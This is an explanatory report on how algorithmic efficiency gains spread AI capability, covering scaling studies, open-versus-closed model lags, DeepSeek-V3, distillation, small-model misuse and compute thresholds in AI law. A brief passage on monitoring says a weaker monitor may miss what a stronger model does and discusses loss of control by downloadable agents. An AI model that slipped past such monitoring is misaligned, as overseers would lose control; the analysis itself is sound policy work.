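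Later work suggests a larger gain. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) trained more than 300 models to find out how the benefit depends on the design, then used the resulting formula to build a model with 17.5 billion parameters. That model was over seven times as efficient as an equivalent "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Forethought places that result at 10²² FLOP and cites *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts*, which estimates a 20× gain at only 10²⁰ FLOP. The two studies disagree about the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute.

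One reason for the low early estimates may be that researchers gave both kinds of model the same amount of text. A commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a forum post announcing the MIT paper, points to a January 2025 experiment. Models that used one expert in eight were about three times as efficient as dense ones, and those that used one in 32 were about six times as efficient. But to get the full benefit, they needed three and six times as much text, respectively, for each parameter in use.

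If the right figure for 2023 were 7× instead of 2×, the total gain would rise from 3,360× to about 11,800×, and scale-dependent methods would account for 97% of it. But 7× may be too high for 2023, since the MIT group notes that some of the better ways of scaling these models came later.

### Improvements that work at any size

Some methods help even a developer with few chips. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call an improvement compute-independent if it brings similar gains in small and large training runs. They call it compute-dependent if it does little in small runs, or even makes the model worse, but helps a lot in large ones.

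They used published results to estimate the gains from compute-dependent methods. The estimates were 20× to 50× for the transformer, about 7× for mixture-of-experts, and 4.8× to 7× for sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. They also trained small models and found that three compute-independent methods, layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, together gave a gain of up to 3.5×. FlashAttention is a faster way of carrying out one of the transformer's main calculations.

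The 3.5× gain shows that research can still make progress on modest hardware. The experiments provide much weaker evidence about compute-dependent methods, because the team tested only one, multi-query attention, and found no gain in training. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a plain account of the work by one of the team, explains that this method reduces the memory a model needs. Its main benefit comes when the finished model is running, which a test of training loss cannot detect. The team's models were also small, with about 165 million parameters, so the case for compute dependence rests mostly on the team's reading of other people's results.

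### Better data or better models

Patel and Han measured the effect of better training text, which none of the experiments above did. They chose a published model recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using different combinations of the two, so a 2019 recipe could be paired with 2025 text, or the reverse. Loss is a poor way to compare models trained on different text, so they used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

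With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data gave a 12.0× efficiency gain, and improvements in models over six years gave 3.7×. Together they gave about 44×, or 1.9× a year, and data accounts for about two thirds of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The two kinds of improvement barely interacted. A fixed effect for the data plus one for the model explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a developer could adopt the newer text without the newer model and still get most of the benefit of the newer text.

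The 2019 text collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public collections drew on the whole web, and their makers trained classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model.

Patel and Han suspect that large models gain less from such filtering, because they can absorb a lot of bad text while small models have little capacity to waste on it. Strict filtering can also leave so little text that a large model has to train on it dozens of times, which works less well than training on more text of lower quality. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If so, the gain from filtering shrinks with scale, unlike the gain from the transformer, which grows.

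Other evidence on data is mixed. The first version of the MIT paper cites a large comparison of training datasets, in runs of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, in which most common web datasets were within a factor of three of each other. The makers of one carefully chosen dataset claimed a 10× gain. The MIT group considered the estimates too uncertain to include in its total.

Better public training data may be the most worrying kind of improvement for misuse by many actors, because anyone can download it and it seems to help small models most. This concern applies less to the leading companies' own data, which they can keep private. Patel and Han did not test synthetic (AI-generated) text, which the leading laboratories use widely.

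### When compute growth looks like better methods

Davidson's example of a method that helps more in larger runs showed how compute growth can look like better algorithms. The size of this effect depends on which older method researchers choose as the baseline. In the first version of the MIT paper, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but its gain over a dense transformer is a constant 2×, which is a growth rate of zero.

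This changes how we should divide up a year's progress. In the earlier example, effective compute grew twelvefold while actual compute grew fourfold, so efficiency rose threefold. Suppose the company had long used a method whose efficiency gain is proportional to compute to the power of 0.25. Fourfold more compute then increases that gain by a factor of 1.4 without any new research. New methods account for only the remaining factor of 2.1, so their share of the year's progress falls from 44% to 30%.

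*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better methods help only as long as training compute keeps pace with them. In that case, if developers stop enlarging their training runs, capability eventually stops improving, even if researchers keep finding new methods.

In the leader-follower example, scale dependence widened the lead in effective compute. It can also widen the gap in loss, even when everyone shares the new method. Suppose the leader has 100 times the follower's compute, and the invented exponents are 0.08 for the old design and 0.10 for the new one. The removable part of the leader's loss is 31% lower than the follower's when both use the old design, and 37% lower when both use the new one. Fogelson and colleagues say that such scale dependence does not change their results, so small developers would still catch up in the long run on a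 measure with an upper limit.

However, a developer doesn't need the largest cluster to benefit from compute-dependent methods. Josephson points out that the most valuable methods in DeepSeek-V3 were of this kind, although export controls had limited the company's access to the best chips. Individuals and small research groups are less likely to benefit. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, need fast connections between chips and enough memory to hold every expert, even though each token uses only a few.

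Past methods may have favoured large training runs partly because companies kept paying for such runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers with a fixed supply of compute might instead find methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. If so, the slow progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP is a poor guide to what researchers could achieve under a lasting limit on compute. This would also apply to AI systems doing research to improve themselves on fixed hardware.

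### Five orders of magnitude

The largest estimates of scale dependence are for training runs far bigger than any in the experiments. According to Epoch AI, the first version of the MIT paper estimated gains at up to 10²³ FLOP from runs of 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, with the LSTMs below 10¹⁷. That extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude, and scale dependence could change over that range.

The group's revisions show how fragile such an extrapolation is. Between the two versions, the measured gains rose slightly, from 6.3× to 7.9× and from 26× to 29×, but the estimate for 2023 fell from 725× to 352×. A small change in the slope of a fitted line has little effect within the range of the data but a large effect far outside it.

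The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while the MIT group found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Settings matter a lot. Turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, cut one small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Better settings at larger sizes might narrow the gap further or change the slope.

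These experiments also leave out reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. Its gains may well depend on scale. Training can only strengthen successful attempts, so a model that never solves a task can't learn from it. Forethought reports that small models also stop improving at a much lower level than large ones, and thinks scale dependence is likely, but finds no conclusive evidence. A clean test would be difficult because reinforcement learning comes after many other choices about data and training. Its main benefit may also be on tasks unlike those used in training, and nobody has proposed a clear way to measure that.

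Epoch AI adds that models had recently become more capable without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent methods cannot easily explain this improvement but better data can, although its effects might also vary with scale.

### Large advances from small experiments

A small experiment can produce a method that brings its largest gains in huge training runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, which eight Nvidia H100 chips running at full speed could do in about an hour and a half. About half of the 36 improvements could have been developed under a limit of eight H100s, or under a limit of the total compute used to train GPT-2.

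The transformer's advantage was already visible at that size. According to Sanderson and colleagues' figures, it matched the best earlier English-to-French translation model with less than a twentieth of the training compute. This is evidence against Josephson's claim that the largest advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate.

Barnett's figures cover only published experiments, so they leave out the compute used for failed attempts and for later checks of whether a method still helped in larger runs. The most famous advances may also be unrepresentative, since very large improvements are easier to notice in small tests than modest improvements are. Among improvements that needed a significant amount of compute, the compute used in experiments rose about 2.5-fold a year.

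Whether small runs can predict the results of large ones matters for future research. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Josephson describes a similar disagreement with Davidson, who argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Davidson also argues that progress has not slowed even though fewer runs are now close to the largest size. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory can now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most outside researchers have.

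The MIT experiments, which also bear on this dispute, found the transformer's steeper curve using models with fewer than 30 million parameters. If that curve holds at 10²³ FLOP, small experiments were enough to show that the transformer would be the better architecture at large scale. If it doesn't, the main evidence that scale-dependent methods dominate progress becomes much weaker.

A small laboratory might therefore discover the next method of this kind, while the owners of the largest clusters get most of the benefit. If the method became public, those owners could immediately apply it to chips they already had, a danger called a hardware overhang.

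## How quickly advanced capability has spread to cheaper systems

If better methods spread dangerous capability, a given level of performance should quickly become cheaper, and cheap or freely downloadable models should soon match earlier leading models. Both have happened. Since 2024, the price of a fixed benchmark result has fallen roughly five- to tenfold a year, and the best downloadable models are several months behind the best closed ones. It is harder to establish how much of this comes from efficiency.

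### The price of a fixed result

AI companies charge for inference by the token, but newer models often write far more tokens before they answer, so the price of an answer can rise even as the price of a token falls. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest token price available at the time. It covers April 2024 to November 2025 and includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The price of reaching a given score on hard science questions and competition mathematics fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The result for software engineering was similar, but it is based on only 19 models.

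Prices fell fastest for strong performance. On the science questions, the price of a score in the highest band fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with only 1.7 in the lowest band.

Epoch AI earlier estimated that the cost of reaching a given score fell by 9× to 900× a year, depending on the task and the score. It now trusts that estimate less, because it ignored reasoning models and could be skewed by developers training for the tests. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a rough figure of 5× to 10× a year. In one example, a score of about 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

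Better methods account for only part of the fall in prices. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the chips. Gundlach and colleagues removed the effect of better chips from the price trend for these models, which left about 3× a year for methods, including better data and distillation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows AI chip performance per dollar growing 1.49× a year. If prices fall sevenfold in a year, better methods and chips leave a factor of about 1.6 to be explained by lower profit margins and anything else.

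Meanwhile, the most capable models have become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the measured progress on the science questions coincided with higher spending on inference. A user with a fixed budget may therefore be able to afford last year's best performance but not this year's.

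### From the data centre to a gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best closed models with open ones small enough to run on a single gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. It fitted a trend to each group and found that the small models were 6 to 12 months behind. The lag was about seven months on two exams of knowledge and reasoning but 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers.

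Memory limits the size of the model such a card can run. An RTX 5090 has 29.8 gibibytes (GiB). Epoch AI allowed 6.6 GiB for about 8,000 tokens of text and 2 GiB for overheads, which leaves room for about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each. A model that reasons for 20,000 tokens needs about 15 GiB for the text, which would lower the limit to roughly 25 billion parameters.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) comes closer to holding hardware constant. Apple's most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026. Over that period, the score of the best open model it could run rose from 10 to 47 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, though the later model fitted only after heavy compression. The best closed model scored 60 in June 2026, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). If both sources used the same version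 of the index, the best open model the laptop could run was still well behind the best closed model.

Models have also needed fewer parameters to reach the same performance. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) collected scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the number of parameters needed to average 35% on six tests had fallen about tenfold in a year.

A smaller model can take as much compute to train as a larger one. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text (C ≈ 6ND), so a developer who trains a model a tenth of the size on ten times as much text uses about the same compute. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the amount of training text per active parameter (a parameter the model uses for a given token) has grown 3.1× a year since 2022. Some of the reduction in model size therefore comes from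 longer training, which made inference cheaper without making training more efficient.

### Open models and closed ones

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best models of any kind between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The average lag was six months if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, gave a lag of three months.

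On any given day, the open models were 8 points lower on Epoch AI's capability index. If a tenfold rise in effective compute adds 15 points, this gap is equivalent to about 3.4 times less effective compute. The true gap is probably larger, because open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions and leading companies do not always release their best models.

An open model can lag by only a few months and still be much less capable than the leading model. yaroslavvb found that GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, scored 51 in June 2026, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older. But the leading model had already reached 60.

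The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open-weight models lag behind leading closed models in cyber capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI warned that the result did not show whether open models would match two closed models from April 2026, whose cyber abilities had jumped sharply. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber than the strongest closed US models.

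Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, ranked differently depending on the test. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% in August on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai had trained it specifically on such work. It trailed both models on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn vulnerabilities into working attacks. When Epoch AI combined cyber benchmarks into one index in October, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed leaders. That isn't evidence that the gap had widened since July, because AISI had used different tests.

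Open models have also become useful for ordinary work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, can do many of the programming and agent tasks that have driven Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

Open models can also be very cheap. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a closed model five months older, on tasks that both solved every time. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These costs are based on advertised prices, which depend on profit margins as well as computing costs.

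Some open-weight models are too large for typical home computers. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take up about 170 GB, too much for a gaming card or a 128 GB laptop.

### How DeepSeek-V3 used a tenth of the compute

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented case of a model nearly matching the leading ones with much less compute. DeepSeek (2024) reported that the full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Sanderson and colleagues compare DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million hours on H100s and performed about as well or worse. They put the compute-equivalent gain at about 11×, but caution that the two models differed in chips and several methods at once.

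Most of the saving comes from the mixture-of-experts design. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion. Both companies trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so by C ≈ 6ND Llama needed about 11 times as much compute (405 / 37). The ratio of GPU-hours is almost exactly the same, so the two companies got about the same number of FLOP from each GPU-hour.

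Matching Meta's use of its chips was an achievement in itself, because mixture-of-experts models tend to leave chips idle. The experts are on different machines, which have to exchange data constantly, and some experts receive far more tokens than others. DeepSeek made three main changes to deal with this:

- **Overlapping work.** A new schedule let chips calculate while data was travelling between machines.
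- **Smaller numbers.** Much of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and are faster to process than the usual 16-bit ones.
- **Balancing the experts.** Earlier models added a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, which can harm quality. DeepSeek instead adjusted the routing after each training step, making overloaded experts less likely to receive tokens and idle ones more likely.

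V3 also compresses the record of earlier tokens that a model keeps while it writes, which mainly makes inference cheaper.

DeepSeek's figures are plausible, though some people doubted them. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard scaling formulas to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the number DeepSeek reported.

The widely quoted cost of training DeepSeek-V3, about $5.6 million, is the number of GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek states that this figure leaves out earlier research and test runs. It also leaves out the cost of training a DeepSeek reasoning model whose outputs V3 learned from in its final stage of training.

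V3 therefore put near-frontier training within reach of more companies, but few, if any, individuals. Even someone who knew the full training method would have needed 2,048 H800 GPUs for about two months. Running the finished model also takes a lot of hardware. Just holding V3 in memory at 4 bits per parameter would take about twelve RTX 5090s.

### Three ways to catch up with less compute

DeepSeek built V3 using its own inventions, published research and the outputs of another model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether these three methods can make up for having ten times less compute than competitors. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

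A developer with less compute than its rivals can try to invent better methods. It has more reason to try risky ideas that save compute, and a failed experiment wastes less compute when training runs are small. But leading developers can afford more experiments and higher salaries, and they gain more from methods that work better at larger scale. Epoch AI notes that scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models built on the transformer all came from OpenAI and Google. It sees no reason to expect faster innovation from developers with less compute.

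Copying a method is easier than inventing one. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of Google DeepMind announcing it. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, some with several times less training compute. But leaders can copy too, especially from open models, and a follower who learns a method today may still need three months for a new training run. When leaders and followers copy each other, the tenfold gap between them stays the same.

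Distillation helps the follower more than the leader, because the follower learns from a model it could not have afforded to train. The results depend heavily on the size of the model being trained and on the test. The table shows the results when DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on the outputs of its reasoning model, R1.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (harder mathematics) | MATH | GPQA Diamond (science) |
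|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A distilled model with 7 billion parameters seems to retain nearly all of its teacher's ability when judged by MATH alone, but it loses much of that ability on AIME and GPQA Diamond. Distilled models can also be brittle, and small ones are often weak at recalling facts.

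Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold. Only about 4 billion tokens of text are needed to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But a student model still needs its own reinforcement learning to reason well in many different settings.

Distillation requires a teacher model that somebody has already trained. If the leaders stopped enlarging their training runs, or kept their best models to themselves, followers would have no stronger models to learn from. Through distillation, the leader's investment in compute therefore helps spread capability too. In the earlier illustration, the risk of misuse was 2% after a compute surprise and 6% after an efficiency surprise. If others can learn from the leader's new model within months, the risk after a compute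 surprise should be closer to 6%.

The observed lags suggest that something like this is happening. By the formula for the follower's wait, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs 2.1 years to catch up if efficiency grows threefold a year, or one year if it grows tenfold. If distillation has the same effect as four times the compute, the effective gap shrinks to 2.5×, and the waits fall to about ten months and five months. One pair of models in Epoch AI's data fits the faster case. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5, with about a tenth of the estimated training compute, and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. However, the compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Efficiency growing more than tenfold a year, or training aimed at the benchmarks, could also explain such a short delay.

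### What small models make possible for attackers

Puri, a researcher at RAND, estimated how much computing power a malicious person would need for AI-assisted disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and sexual extortion. Puri broke past campaigns into the text, images and audio they would require, and measured the compute needed to generate them with models of under 30 billion parameters. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer-grade hardware. Legitimate workloads such as protein research needed more compute than the attacks, which makes the attacks hard to stop by restricting chips.

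The simulation measured the cost of producing the material, not whether it would work. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough, but cites some evidence that they can be. In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a group of people. In others, participants recognised fake images and fake speech only about 60% of the time. These harms are serious but far from catastrophic, and the simulations do not show whether small models could help someone make biological weapons.

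The cyber results are more worrying. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. AISI found that the safeguards in the open models it tested barely interfered with its evaluations. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer monitor or ban users, or withdraw the model.

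So far there is no sign of a large effect on the public. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, polls of US adults in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. This is weak reassurance, because GLM-5.3's weights had been public for a few weeks at most by the September poll, and a survey of individuals would miss most attacks on companies and governments.

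### Whether cheap models help defenders as much

Defenders can buy the same cheap inference, and Firefox's developer, Mozilla, is the clearest example. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them severe, and that Mozilla delivered fixes to hundreds of millions of users. After Mozilla gained access to the stronger Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

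Those gains came from closed models, some of which defenders could use before the public could. Because open models lag behind, other software owners have a few months to do the same. But attackers can learn from each published fix where the weakness was. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release who thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. But the article also reports that the AI platform Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a break-in.

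Low prices are a clear advantage for monitoring. In AISI's tests, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, having DeepSeek V4-Pro check everything Opus 4.5 reads and writes would add about 1.4% to the cost of running Opus 4.5. However, a weaker monitor may not recognise what a stronger model is doing.

Safety testing benefits less from falling prices, because testers need to run the newest models, which cost more each year. Gundlach and colleagues note that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on one set of puzzles. In their data, the total cost of running benchmarks stayed level or rose, even as the price of reaching any given score fell.

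Much of this defence is aimed at misuse, and the lag it relies on does little against loss of control, which could begin with the newest model. The spread of capability would matter more once people could download a model that can act dangerously by itself, because nobody could recall the copies. Cheaper inference would let more of those copies run. Epoch AI estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying computing power grew 2.6-fold.

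### Causes that the lags do not separate

None of these measurements isolates efficiency. Each would also change for other reasons, even if training methods stayed the same.

| Measurement | Recent figure | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a fixed score | Falls 5× to 10× a year | Cheaper chips, lower profit margins |
| Lag before a gaming card can match the leaders | 6 to 12 months | More memory on the card, release of small models |
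| Lag of open models | 4 to 7 months | Companies' decisions to publish or withhold weights |
| Model size needed for a fixed score | Fell about 10× in a year | Longer training, distillation from larger models |

Training aimed at popular benchmarks can flatter all four.

Developers' decisions about whether to publish weights can by themselves change the measured lag between open and closed models. Epoch AI points out that Meta, once the leading advocate of open models, has been moving away from them, while the Chinese company Baidu opened its models after DeepSeek's success. If every leading open developer stopped publishing weights, the measured lag would grow month by month, even though training would be no less efficient.

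A better test of the access effect would measure how much compute developers need to reach a fixed capability without using a stronger model's outputs. Few developers publish enough about their training data for anyone to check whether they used such outputs. Until they do, a short lag is good evidence that others can soon use a capability, but not that they could have built it themselves.

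## Laws and proposals that measure or limit computing power

Most rules for advanced AI apply to developers who train large models, with size measured in FLOP. Such a rule can treat two equally capable models differently. Suppose the two laboratories in the opening example had both planned a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The laboratory that bought ten times as many chips uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and crosses the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law, but the laboratory that found a tenfold better method gets the same capability from 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and stays below it.

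### What the legal thresholds trigger

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine in August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations | Tell the government about training plans, security measures and the results of safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
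| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations, with a similar revenue test | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |

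*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, 1,000 of these chips would reach the European threshold in about a year, and 10,000 would reach the American ones in about the same time.

None of these rules forbids a large training run. In Europe, a model above the threshold is presumed to be among the most capable and to be one that could pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as risky, so the rules can still cover an efficient model, but only if someone first notices what it can do.

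A compute threshold can give warning before the model exists, which no capability test can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that a developer usually knows one to three weeks before the main training run that the model will cross the threshold.

### How efficiency erodes a threshold

If efficiency grows threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁵ FLOP in about 2.1 years. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the same reduction will take one year. The table continues both trends.

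| Years from now | FLOP needed at 3× a year | FLOP needed at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 10²² |

At the faster rate, the computing power needed to match a model that California's law covers today would fall below even the European threshold soon after the first year. A small developer could then build an equally capable model without any of the duties in the earlier table. Even above the computing thresholds, the revenue test would exempt many such developers from the heaviest American duties.

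Growing budgets have the opposite effect, because they push more models over a fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025, and two above 10²⁶. They projected that the world's AI compute would grow about fourfold a year and divided it among training runs of different sizes in the pattern seen from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (45 to 148). Not all of these would fall under European or American law, since some will be available only elsewhere.

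A fixed threshold on computing power can become both too broad and too narrow. Regulators have to process a growing number of models that exceed it but are no longer remarkable, while models as capable as those that once worried them fall below it.

### Thresholds as a first filter

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute is a questionable guide to risk and that thresholds based on it may soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler, writing partly in reply, accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, but they think it works well as a first filter. In their view, a company whose model crosses the threshold should have to report and test it, and the test results should then decide which precautions the company has to take. If the model turned out to be harmless, the company would have done some extra paperwork and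 testing.

They also argue that the alternatives are worse for this purpose. Capability tests need a finished model, and nobody knows how many users a model will have until after its release. Effective compute would account for better methods and track risk more closely, but regulators would need a reliable estimate of the efficiency factor, and published estimates of its growth differ enormously. Training compute is easier to calculate, and outsiders such as cloud companies can help check it.

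This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, but a weaker one to the complaint that they miss dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler expect efficiency gains to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust. If efficiency improves 3× a year, a regulator who reviews the threshold every six months would need to divide it by 1.7 each time to keep covering the same capability. At 10× a year, they would need to divide it by 3.2.

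Changes in how developers train models after pretraining have also made compute a less reliable guide. In 2024, Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pretraining compute, because later training usually added about 1%, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. The 2025 study, which Heim co-wrote, recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to changes in the released model's parameters, with specific exceptions. By then, about 20% of the compute DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1 had come after pretraining. California's law counts later training too. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes a problem that counting every operation doesn't solve: training a model to reason turns compute into capability at a different rate from pretraining, so the same total can produce very different models.

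### Which way to move the threshold

Erben and colleagues advise the EU to raise the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶ FLOP, even though efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. They think the present threshold would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators should focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced. Society may also have adapted to capabilities that were dangerous when they were new. They suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, looking at how many models it covers, what recent models can do and how fast efficiency is growing.

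They also suggest tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. Kumar and Manning expect such a threshold to cover a stable number of new models, with a median of 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028.

A comparison with invented starting figures shows what each choice would leave out. Suppose the threshold today is 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest run is 10²⁷ FLOP, training runs grow fourfold a year and efficiency triples. After two years:

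| Type of threshold | New threshold | Effective compute of the smallest model covered |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10²⁶ FLOP | 9 × 10²⁶ |
| A tenth of the largest run | 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |
| Lowered as efficiency grows | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ |

The last column uses today's methods as the reference. Under the moving threshold, the largest exempt model has about 140 times the effective compute of today's largest exempt model. That may be acceptable to someone who worries mainly about loss of control, which depends on the most capable systems. But a moving threshold is a poor way to prevent misuse, because a harmful capability remains harmful after better models appear. Lowering the threshold keeps that capability covered, but the regulator must be able to handle a rapidly growing number of developers.

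Erben and colleagues say that the EU has to decide whether it wants early warning of new capabilities or continuing coverage of old ones. That choice largely determines how much gains in algorithmic efficiency weaken the law. A threshold near the frontier works for early warning as long as leading developers keep training the largest models. Continuing coverage gets harder every year, even if no company tries to avoid the rules.

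### A hard cap on training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to prevent the early creation of superintelligent AI, has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the proposed limit.

Forethought assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a cap on compute alone would gradually stop working. The agreement would therefore also prohibit research on better AI algorithms, although the proposal describes banning research as controversial and normally a bad idea.

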